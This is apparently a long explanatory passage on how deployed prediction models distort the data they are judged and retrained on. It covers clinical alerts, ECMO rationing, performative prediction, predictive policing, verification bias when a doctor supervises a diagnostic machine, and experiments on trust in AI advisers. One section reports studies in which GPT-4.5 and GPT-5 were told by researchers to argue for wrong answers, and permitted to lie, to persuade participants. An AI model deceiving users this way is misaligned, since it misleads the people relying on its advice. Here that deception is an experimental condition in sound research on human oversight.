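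A much worse system could leave the same records. If only 20 of the 100 patients were going to deteriorate and the treatment did nothing, the hospital would see the same 20 events. It would also see 20 if 10 patients were going to deteriorate and the treatment failed to help them and harmed 10 others. The hospital can't distinguish between these possibilities using only a list of alerts and outcomes.

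*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not fall that low, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy, so doctors may stop trusting them.

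The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain the model. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* recommends always retraining after a significant and sustained loss of performance, once the team has ruled out errors elsewhere in the system. In the alert example, following this advice harms patients. A model retrained on last year's records gives the same kind of patient a risk of 20%, so the alerts stop, treatment stops, and 60 patients deteriorate. Retraining again on the records from that year brings the alerts back. The hospital would alternate between 20 and 60 deteriorations a year, an average of 40, whereas leaving the model alone would keep the number at 20.

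Training on all the years together doesn't solve the problem. The average risk in the records then stays near the 50% threshold, the alerts are on in only one year out of four, and an average of 50 patients deteriorate each year. The swings would probably be smaller in real hospitals, because doctors also notice sick patients without an alert.

### Retraining that entrenches a mistake

Retraining a model reinforces its self-fulfilling predictions. Hospitals ration ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, because it is costly and risky. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant. Patients like this one get no ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for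 them. If ECMO had meanwhile improved enough for many of them to survive, the hospital would have no way to notice.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated such a loop using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation changed the outcome to death, as though doctors had trusted the model and given only palliative care. The researchers then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process, keeping a separate set of unaltered records for testing.

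In one experiment, the false positive rate (the share of survivors the model wrongly predicted would die) started at 20% and kept rising with successive updates, while the AUC (area under the curve) remained stable. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half.

This is possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If retraining added 20 points to everyone's risk score, the order would stay the same, but many more survivors would cross the threshold at which doctors act. The researchers tried to bring the false positive rate back to 20% by resetting the threshold after each update, but this failed because some wrongly flagged survivors were already counted as deaths in the data they had to use.

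A hospital would have the same difficulty. The false positive rate revealed the problem in the simulation because the test records were unaltered, but a hospital's records from after deployment include the deaths that the model helped to cause. Records from before deployment don't include those deaths, though they may describe a different mix of patients.

In the simulation, a model trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did worse than one updated every year on accurate records, but better than one updated on records that its own forecasts had affected. Refitting on only the latest year, which earlier research had favoured for adapting quickly to a new records system, was among the worst options. The false positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes overruled the model. Adam and his co-authors describe the simulation as a worst case. It makes the extreme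 assumption that every patient who would otherwise have survived dies if the doctor accepts a wrong forecast of death.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Harm can occur without retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the wrong patients.

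As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. In the slow group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 50 survive under the old policy of treating everyone, but only 30 survive without radiotherapy. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months. The AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors more easily.

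A rising AUC can also be a good sign, depending on whether the model predicts something desirable, such as survival, or undesirable, such as a heart attack, and on whom doctors treated before they had the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple setting in which doctors treat patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

| Predicted outcome | Treated before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
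|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Desirable | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

If no one had treated the flagged patients before the alert existed, the alert would belong in the last row, where a falling AUC is a sign of success. The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet these conditions exactly. The paper offers the table for checking past deployments and advises against relying on it for new ones.

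A calibration check would have shown a change at the cancer centre, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But the successful alert is also badly calibrated, because it predicted a 60% risk and the observed rate was 20%. The paper proves that, in its setting, a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not improved any group's outcomes by changing treatment. This is a problem for monitoring plans that track only predictive performance.

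### Where repeated retraining leads

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these loops a general mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model's predictions. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model. If it isn't, the relevant measure is the performative risk, which is the model's average error on the cases it helps to produce:

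PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(Z; θ) is the error on a single case Z. A model θ\* is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on D(θ\*). Retraining it on new data gives back the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest PR(θ) when every model is judged on the distribution that it would itself produce.

The paper mentions a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Its formal example is a biased coin, but the same arithmetic works for the bank. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and the higher interest adds 2 points to the default rate for every 10 points of predicted risk above 50%. A model trained on old data predicts 70%, and 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction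 and the default rate both settle at 75%. The bank's records then contain no sign of a problem, although 5 in every 100 borrowers default only because of the higher interest.

The optimal model is even worse for these borrowers. If the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the performative risk is lowest at a prediction of about 83%, which raises the actual default rate to about 77%. The prediction is too high, but defaults also become easier to predict as they become more common, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds. The model is optimal only in minimizing prediction error, so a bank that wanted fewer defaults would need a different objective.

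Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and small changes to the model have only small effects on the distribution. The patient alert doesn't meet the second condition. Treatment ends when a score drops from just above 50% to just below it, so retraining keeps switching the alert on and off. Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models end up with the highest possible performative risk.

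People can also change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. In an example from Microsoft Research, a university admits students with test scores above 1400. In one group of applicants, qualified students score above 1200, so many of them can expect a rejection and have less reason to invest in their studies. The next year fewer qualified people score between 1200 and 1500, and the university raises its threshold to 1500, which discourages the group further. The university's earlier threshold helped produce the data that support the higher one. In the researchers' model, subsidising the cost of studying raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate, but setting separate thresholds for each group sometimes made matters worse.

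### Police patrols and recorded crime

In predictive policing, the action also determines which outcomes people record. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, so a forecast that sends them to a district also makes it more likely that the next data will come from there. Ensign and colleagues studied this in 2018 with a model that allocates patrols according to past discoveries. According to Adam and colleagues' summary of the result, if the model counts only the crimes that police discover, it eventually sends all the police to whichever of two areas has more crime, even if the difference is slight.

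A simplified calculation shows why. Two districts start with 50 officers each, and each officer in the north discovers 10% more crimes than each officer in the south. Every month the department divides its officers in proportion to the previous month's discoveries. The north has more discoveries per officer and, after the first month, more officers too, so the ratio of northern to southern officers grows by 10% every month. After two years about 91% of the officers are in the north, although dividing them in proportion to actual crime would put about 52% there.

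Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and his co-authors point out. The north could then become safer while its recorded crime goes up. To find out whether its patrols work, a department needs a measure that doesn't depend on where it sends them, such as a survey asking residents of both districts whether they have been victims of crime.

### What a doctor infers from a prediction

Even an accurate prediction can mislead someone who doesn't know what actions led to the outcomes in the training data. Suppose a model tells a doctor that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data received little treatment, aggressive treatment might extend this patient's life. If they received the strongest treatment available, treating this patient aggressively would probably only add to their suffering. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026), which gives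 this example, studies how a perfectly rational user would learn from such a model. The simulated user knows what type of model it is and how much data it was trained on, but can't see the data. The user treats each prediction as evidence about how well the treatment works, updates their beliefs by the rules of probability, and chooses a dose.

In a simplified version of their set-up, a patient weighs 80 kg and will live for 4 months plus one month for each unit of treatment. Similar patients received 12 units in the past, so the model correctly predicts 16 months. The doctor has to choose between 10 and 20 units and will give the higher dose only if it adds more than 5 months, which it would, since the extra 10 units add 10 months.

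Before seeing the prediction, the doctor correctly believes that each unit adds a month, but is wrongly certain that past patients received 30 units. The doctor therefore expects the model to predict 34 months. When it predicts 16, the doctor concludes that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months each, and that ten extra units would add only 4. The doctor gives the lower dose, and the patient loses 10 months of life. Without the model, the doctor would have correctly chosen the higher dose.

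The doctor's reasoning was sound apart from one false belief about the training data. In the full simulations, the user was less certain and could revise several beliefs at once, but a belief about past treatment that was wrong enough still led to worse outcomes than having no model. The model helped when the user was mistaken about the treatment's effect and the user's other beliefs were correct, because the predictions then helped the user correct the mistake.

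Nyberg and colleagues conclude that providers should document how patients in the training data were treated, and that users need proper training. They also suggest asking future users what they believe about the data, simulating their decisions, and correcting any belief that leads to harm. The experiments used artificial data, simple linear relationships and a single prediction per user. They therefore don't show how often real doctors make this mistake, or whether doctors would discover it after more cases.

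### Recording the action and predicting its effect

A hospital can start by recording what staff did after each alert. The record has to include informal responses, such as a nurse checking on the patient more often. In the patient-alert example, it would show that all 100 flagged patients received treatment, so the 20% shouldn't be read as the model's precision. The hospital still couldn't work out the true figure of 60%, because it would have no untreated patients for comparison. If doctors had left 20 of the 100 untreated, they would probably have chosen the ones who looked healthiest, and those patients' outcomes would understate the risk to the others.

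An easy precaution is to leave flagged patients out of the retraining data. In the simulation by Adam and his co-authors, this came closest to the results of an ideal method that had a complete list of the records the model had corrupted. But the model then gets no new data on the patients it rates most at risk, even if a new drug has changed their prospects.

A more ambitious fix is to predict the outcome under each possible action, which is called prediction under intervention. The doctor would see that a patient has a 60% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it, instead of a single risk. This is also more useful for choosing whom to treat. A patient whose risk falls from 90% to 88% gains much less from treatment than one whose risk falls from 40% to 10%, but an ordinary risk score would rank the first patient higher.

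Developers can estimate these risks best from large randomised trials of the treatment. With ordinary hospital records, they have to assume that the data include every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This assumption is often false, as in the case of the loan officer who knew things that weren't in the file, and developers can't confirm it from the records alone. Balcarcel and his co-authors add that the calculations may be too demanding for a system that has to advise doctors in real time.

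### Withholding the alert at random

The hospital can also create the missing comparison by withholding the alert for some patients at random. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping a "holdout set" of patients whose care the risk score doesn't guide, and updating the model on their outcomes, which the score can't have affected.

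Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients and the hospital withholds the alert for 100 of them. If nobody treats these 100, about 60% will deteriorate, compared with 20% of the patients whose doctors saw the alert. The hospital can now estimate the model's precision to within about 10 percentage points, and knows that the alert prevents about 40 deteriorations per 100 flagged patients. But about 40 of the 100 patients deteriorated because the alert was withheld. In practice, doctors would treat some of the 100 on their own judgement, which would reduce the harm. The comparison would then measure what the alert adds to ordinary care, which the hospital needs to know to decide whether to keep the alert.

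A larger holdout set makes the score more accurate for everyone else but leaves more patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give conditions under which a best size exists, and show how to estimate it for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

Their calculation doesn't show whether it is acceptable to withhold the score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a benefit to patients overall may not be enough to justify it, especially without informed consent, and that withholding must not expose anyone to an unacceptable risk of harm. It also points out that the alternatives are to let the model go out of date or to update it on data that it has distorted. If nobody recorded the treatments that followed each score, a holdout set may be the only sound way to update the model.

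Withholding some alerts seems easiest to justify when a hospital introduces an alert and nobody knows whether it helps, or when there aren't enough staff to respond to every alert anyway. It is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alert prevents serious harm. Adam and his co-authors reject randomised decisions in the clinic for a different reason, that doctors would lose trust in a system that treats two similar patients differently. Telling doctors about the holdout set in advance might reduce this problem, but they could then watch the patients without alerts more closely, which would weaken the comparison.

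### Judging a system by its effect on outcomes

To decide whether to use a system at all, the hospital can compare what happens to patients with and without it, which doesn't require knowing the system's precision. A before-and-after comparison is cheap, but it also picks up the effects of any other changes made at the same time, such as new staff or a different treatment guideline. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns the model to some doctors, wards or hospitals and not others. If wards with the alert have 50 deteriorations per 1,000 patients and similar wards without it have 90, the alert prevents about 40 per 1,000, even if it looks inaccurate in the records.

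Randomising whole wards also avoids a weakness of withholding individual alerts. A doctor who sees alerts for some patients may learn to recognise the same signs in others, which makes the two groups more alike. But patients in the same ward share staff and routines, so a trial needs many wards to separate the effect of the alert from differences between wards.

Such trials are expensive and can take years. By the end, the model may be out of date, or the definition of the outcome may have changed. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one, and a trial under way at the time would have had to change its measure of success partway through. Deaths and days in intensive care are safer measures because their definitions seldom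 change, but a trial may need many more patients to detect an effect on deaths than on diagnoses.

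## Why a human supervisor may never learn whether the machine is better

A hospital can run a trial to find out whether an alert helps its patients. A doctor who works with a diagnostic model usually has only her own cases to go on, and she must decide for each patient whether to follow the model or overrule it. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show mathematically that this experience may not teach her whether she or the model is better, even after thousands of patients.

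### The model

The doctor sees a long series of patients, and a share p of them, the base rate, have cancer. For each patient, she forms her own judgment, positive or negative, and the machine gives an alarm or an all-clear. The doctor and the machine each have a sensitivity, the share of patients with cancer they flag, and a specificity, the share of patients without cancer they clear.

The doctor knows p, her own accuracy, and that the machine is one of two types, but not which one. When they disagree, she should follow the machine if it is the better type and her own judgment if it is the worse type. Her belief b is the probability she gives to the better type. From p, b and the two signals, she works out the chance that the patient has cancer, and she orders a biopsy if that chance is at least the action threshold r. Because the stakes are high, she always does what looks best for the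 patient in front of her and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

Only a biopsy reveals the truth. When she has a result, she updates b by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in log-odds, ln(b/(1 − b)). These are 0 when b is 50% and 2.2 when b is 90%. To the log-odds she adds

ln [P(machine's signal | truth, better type) / P(machine's signal | truth, worse type)].

If the doctor orders no biopsy, she gets no new evidence, and her belief about whether the machine is better doesn't change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, after the problem in medical statistics. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, summarise the idea as learning only when one follows the machine. That is slightly inaccurate, because a doctor who orders a biopsy for a patient the machine cleared also finds out whether the machine was right.

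### A better machine that the doctor keeps doubting

Suppose the better type of machine has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the worse type 0.7, and the doctor 0.8. One patient in five has cancer, and the doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 20%. With these numbers, she follows the machine whenever she thinks it is more likely than not to be the better type, and otherwise relies on her own judgment.

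The machine is in fact the better type, and at first the doctor follows it. Of every 100 patients, it flags 18 of the 20 with cancer and 8 of the 80 without. Each confirmed alarm adds ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 to her log-odds that the machine is the better type. Each false alarm subtracts ln 3 = 1.10, because the worse type would be three times as likely to flag a healthy patient. Over 100 patients, her log-odds change by 18 × 0.25 − 8 × 1.10, or about −4.3. If she began 90% sure that she had the better machine, she would typically be down to 50% after about 50 patients.

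She then goes back to her own judgment, and her trust in the machine recovers. She orders biopsies for 32 patients in every 100, half of them ill, and finds that the machine was right about 29 of the 32. The log-odds rise by about 3.7 per 100 patients until she starts following the machine again, then they fall, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

She and the machine disagree about 26 patients in every 100. Ten of these seemed healthy to her, but the machine flagged them. While she follows the machine, she orders biopsies for all ten, and about six turn out to be healthy, so she was right in most of the disagreements she can check. She suspected the other 16 were ill, but the machine cleared them. The machine is right about 14 of these, but she never finds out because they don't get biopsies.

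For a general formula, let α stand for sensitivity and β for specificity, with subscripts B and W for the better and worse types. While the doctor follows a better machine, the log-odds change on average, per patient, by

p α_B ln(α_B/α_W) + (1 − p)(1 − β_B) ln[(1 − β_B)/(1 − β_W)].

In the example, this quantity is negative whenever p is below about 0.33. For a worse machine, α_W and β_W replace α_B and β_B outside the logarithms, and the sign changes when p is about 0.65.

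### A worse machine that the doctor comes to trust

The opposite mistake can occur only when the base rate is high. Suppose 70% of the patients referred to a specialist clinic have some condition, and the doctor operates when a patient's probability of having it is at least 70%. Only the operation confirms the diagnosis. This time the machine is the worse type, and the doctor again follows it at first.

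Of 100 patients, 70 have the condition, and the machine flags 49 of them along with 9 healthy ones. About 84% of its alarms are right, mainly because most of the patients are ill. Each correct alarm adds 0.25 to the surgeon's log-odds that the machine is better, and each false alarm subtracts 1.10, so the log-odds rise by 49 × 0.25 − 9 × 1.10, or about 2.4. She doesn't count the 21 ill patients the machine missed, because she doesn't operate on them.

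The supervisor may still discover that the machine is not better. An early run of false alarms can make her go back to her own judgment. She then operates on some patients the machine cleared and sees what it missed, and her trust in it falls quickly. But if she starts 90% sure that the machine is better, there is a more than 50% chance that she will never doubt it enough to stop following it.

### When the doctor learns the truth

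De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this doctor with two simpler ones. One always acts on her own judgment but notes what the machine advised, and the other always follows the machine. The table gives the long-run result for each, using the thresholds from the example.

| Machine | Base rate | Acts on own judgment alone | Always follows the machine | Follows whichever seems better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
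| Better | Below 0.33 | Learns the truth | Concludes it is worse | Wavers for ever |
| Better | Above 0.33 | Learns the truth | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| Worse | Below 0.65 | Learns the truth | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| Worse | Above 0.65 | Learns the truth | Concludes it is better | Settles on the truth or on the error, by chance |

A doctor who acts on her own judgment always learns whether the machine is better, because its advice doesn't affect which patients she checks. She checks some patients the machine flagged and some it cleared, so she tests both kinds of advice. This assumes that the doctor and the machine make mistakes independently. If the machine is the better type, learning this way also leads to more mistakes, because she makes 20 per 100 patients where it would have made 10.

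Switching between following and overruling the machine is safer than always following it. When the machine is better and the base rate is low, a doctor who always follows it ends up certain that it is worse, while one who switches keeps returning to it. She switches because she can't make up her mind, though an onlooker might mistake this for skilled teamwork. The paper offers this as a new explanation of why people and machines seem to complement each other.

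Some machines are most useful in combination with a doctor, but she can also fail to learn how to use these correctly. With one type, she should order a biopsy only if her reading and the machine's are both positive. With a second type, she should order one if either reading is positive. If she has the second type and the disease is rare enough, she becomes certain that she has the first. She then waits for two positive readings and misses cancers she would have found by acting on one.

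### How much depends on ignoring the other patients

The finding that a doctor may never learn whether the machine is better depends almost entirely on the assumption that she learns nothing from the patients she leaves alone. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in an appendix that if she also learns from those patients, and uses Bayes' rule correctly, she always discovers whether the machine is better, even if she never finds out whether those patients were ill.

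In the first example, she and the machine both clear 58 of every 100 patients. With a worse machine, they would both clear only 46, so each joint all-clear is mild evidence that the machine is better and should add 0.23 to the log-odds. The 58 all-clears together add about 13.4, which easily outweighs the 4.3 that she loses on the alarms. By the paper's formula, she would settle on the truth in this example even if she gave joint all-clears only about a third of their proper weight.

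She could even have learned from the biopsies alone. The better type of machine should be right in 69% of its alarms (18 of 26) and the worse type in 37% (14 of 38), so a doctor who compared her results with these figures would soon know which machine she had. The doctor in the model goes wrong because she treats the patients who had a biopsy as if nobody had selected them. This psychological assumption is plausible, since Hogarth and colleagues argued that people do this by default, but the theorems don't show how many doctors reason this way.

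On the other hand, the model gives its doctor information that real doctors often lack, such as the base rate and the accuracy of each type of machine. Suppose she knows only that the machine gave 18 correct alarms and 8 false ones among 100 patients. Its sensitivity is 90% if 20 of them had cancer but 60% if 30 did, and she can't tell which from her results. Published accuracy figures may not help much. A 2026 review, *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, found that verification bias was the most frequent bias in studies of thyroid nodules, because usually only nodules that surgeons removed had a confirmed diagnosis. According to the review, AI models trained and tested on these patients probably look better than they are.

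The model also leaves out time. Many missed cancers come to light later, and a doctor who hears about them will learn more than the doctor in the model. But Qi and Wang note that new AI systems often appear within months, so what the doctor has learned may apply to a version no longer in use.

Qi and Wang model the effects of a lasting misjudgment of the AI. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours between checking the AI's output and taking on more projects. A worker who overrates the AI checks too little, and over a certain range, a larger and more capable AI leads to fewer successful projects. A worker who underrates the AI still gains from a larger one, but gains less.

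### Algorithm aversion

The usual explanation for overruling a good machine is algorithm aversion, which means distrusting algorithms more than their performance justifies. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the idea in 2015. In their experiments, as Qi and Wang summarise them, people avoided an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human. ESMT Berlin, the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, presents their model as an alternative explanation. The doctor in the first example has no bias against machines and counts the machine's successes and failures fairly, but she sees a misleading selection of them.

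Missing outcomes can't explain the 2015 result, since those participants had seen the algorithm outperform people. They also don't obviously explain why, in a study by Filiz and colleagues that Qi and Wang cite, 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions but only 51% did for more serious ones. So aversion is real, though it seems to be neither strong nor universal. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion among consumers of about a fifth of a standard deviation, with large differences between contexts. Another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, and otherwise preferred a human, according to MIT Sloan.

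This last finding makes the two explanations harder to separate. A doctor who has seen mostly the machine's false alarms will sincerely believe it is less capable than she is, and a survey would record her as averse to AI. A hospital could distinguish between the explanations by showing her the results for all patients, including those who would not normally have a biopsy. If she still overrules a machine that clearly does better than she does, missing results are not the reason. She might be averse to it or bad at combining its advice with her own view of a case. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found the second problem among professional radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight.

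Aversion and missing results can also occur together. De Véricourt and Gurkan add mistrust to their model by multiplying the weight the doctor gives to each of the machine's mistakes. In the first example, a doctor who counts mistakes a little more than twice as heavily as she should stops wavering and becomes permanently convinced that the better machine is worse than she is. In the clinic with the worse machine, the same bias helps her, and counting mistakes about 25% too heavily is enough to ensure that she eventually recognizes the machine is worse. Training that makes staff more trusting could therefore do harm if nobody has established that the machine is better.

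### Checking patients whom nobody would have treated

The doctor in the model would learn whether the machine is better if she saw a result for every patient, but few hospitals could justify a biopsy for everyone. A hospital can instead biopsy a random sample of the patients who would otherwise not get one, much as a lender can make trial loans to applicants it would otherwise refuse.

The most useful patients to sample are those the doctor suspected and the machine cleared. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements can show which is better. The first example has 16 such patients in every 100. If the hospital checks one in four of them at random and counts each result four times, it can expect a tally of about 14 correct judgements for the machine and 2 for the doctor. The doctor already orders biopsies for the other ten disputed patients, and she is right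 about six of them and the machine about four. The total is then about 18 to 8 in the machine's favour, but the doctor had seen only the results from those ten patients, where she did better. A hospital would want to count a missed cancer more heavily than an unnecessary biopsy, but the machine would still score higher in this example.

These biopsies are also easier to justify than most, because about one in ten of these patients has cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 of those whom both the doctor and the machine cleared. The hospital should still check a few of the cleared patients, since it would otherwise never discover a kind of cancer that both miss.

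All of this requires the doctor to record her judgment before she sees the machine's advice. Otherwise her judgment is no longer independent of the machine's. After seeing an all-clear, for example, she may dismiss a suspicion she would otherwise have acted on, and the case then looks like one where they agreed. Recording judgments first takes time with every patient, so a hospital that uses the machine to save time could ask for it in a random sample of cases instead.

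*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the people who had a biopsy, the scan seems to catch 91% of cancers (50 of 55). If those people were typical of others with the same scan result, there would be about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, and the scan would really catch 57%. But this estimate depends on the five cancers found after normal scans. If there had been two, it would be 77%, and if there had been eight, it would be 45%. The usual corrections are unreliable when there are few missed cases to count, so a hospital may have to collect results for years or share them with other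 hospitals.

Researchers have checked negative results on a large scale. In a Swiss study of cervical screening, *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional*, 502 of the 12,508 women who were negative on both tests still had a closer examination with a biopsy. Where doctors saw no abnormal area, they took the sample with a brush.

Doctors can also wait and see who falls ill, which is cheaper than giving everyone the definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the rest, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. But if doctors use the best test to check the machine's alarms and a weaker one to check its all-clears, they will overlook some of the cases it missed, and it will look more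 accurate than it is.

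## What experiments show about feedback on AI advice

The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model learns by a formula, and only from the patients who have a biopsy. Real people may learn differently, even when they see every result. Experiments can test this, because researchers know the right answer to each question and can choose whether to reveal it.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

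*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions, discussed some with an adviser, and could then change their answers. The 30 questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and each had two possible answers. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

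Each participant discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" adviser did so on two, and an "unhelpful" adviser never did. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

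Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and its fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). About half of its 420 participants got a one-line hint from the AI instead of a conversation, and the table omits them. Experiment 4 gave everyone feedback and compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers recruited from among the participants.

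| Experiment | People | Feedback | Switched, helpful adviser | Switched, mixed adviser | Switched, unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times with different students, so Experiment 3 is better evidence that feedback caused the difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be chance (p = .351), so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. The one-line hints persuaded fewer people but followed the same pattern, with 25% against 6% with feedback and 19% against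 16% without it.

Feedback did not make people more cautious overall. In Experiment 3, the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question, whether it had been helpful or unhelpful until then, so everyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. Feedback made people less likely to follow the unhelpful adviser but more likely to follow the helpful one into its first mistake. Averaged over the two advisers, about 44% of people with feedback and 43% without were misled. In ordinary use, listening to an adviser that had been right four times in a row would be sensible. But feedback on earlier answers only helped people judge how reliable the adviser was in general, and gave them no way to spot the case where it was wrong.

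Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and tend to lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people the first time it disagreed with them, before it had a track record. Experiment 3 fits this conclusion less well, because feedback raised the helpful adviser's persuasion rate (from 38% to 67%) about as much as it lowered the unhelpful adviser's (from 48% to 21%). In the first two experiments, people had little trust left to gain, since the helpful adviser persuaded 90% of them even without feedback.

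In Experiment 4, a good record helped the AI but made no significant difference for human advisers. One possible reason is that the human advisers didn't know enough to defend even a correct answer. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

The conditions were artificial. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and all five conversations took place in one session. Most participants were students at one American university, and everyone who took part without feedback was a student. An assistant instructed to argue for wrong answers may also be more or less persuasive than one that makes unintended mistakes.

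### Errors that people notice and then ignore

People without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet on the fifth question, those who had more often resisted the adviser trusted it as much as the others did. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

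Even people who judged an adviser unreliable often followed it. In Experiment 1, participants rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still switched to its answer on the last question. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they trust a model could therefore misjudge how often they follow it. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion.

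Feedback also left people unsure why the adviser was wrong. Participants in Experiment 1 rated "it made errors" and "somebody told it to mislead me" as about equally likely explanations for the unhelpful adviser (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The difference matters because if an assistant makes mistakes, it is worth asking again or checking its sources, but if someone has set it up to mislead, it is better to stop using it.

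### Human–AI synergy with and without feedback

An explanation might help a person judge the advice on a particular case, if they can tell good explanations from bad ones. Berger and colleagues found some evidence that this depends on feedback. They reanalysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected for a 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI synergy.

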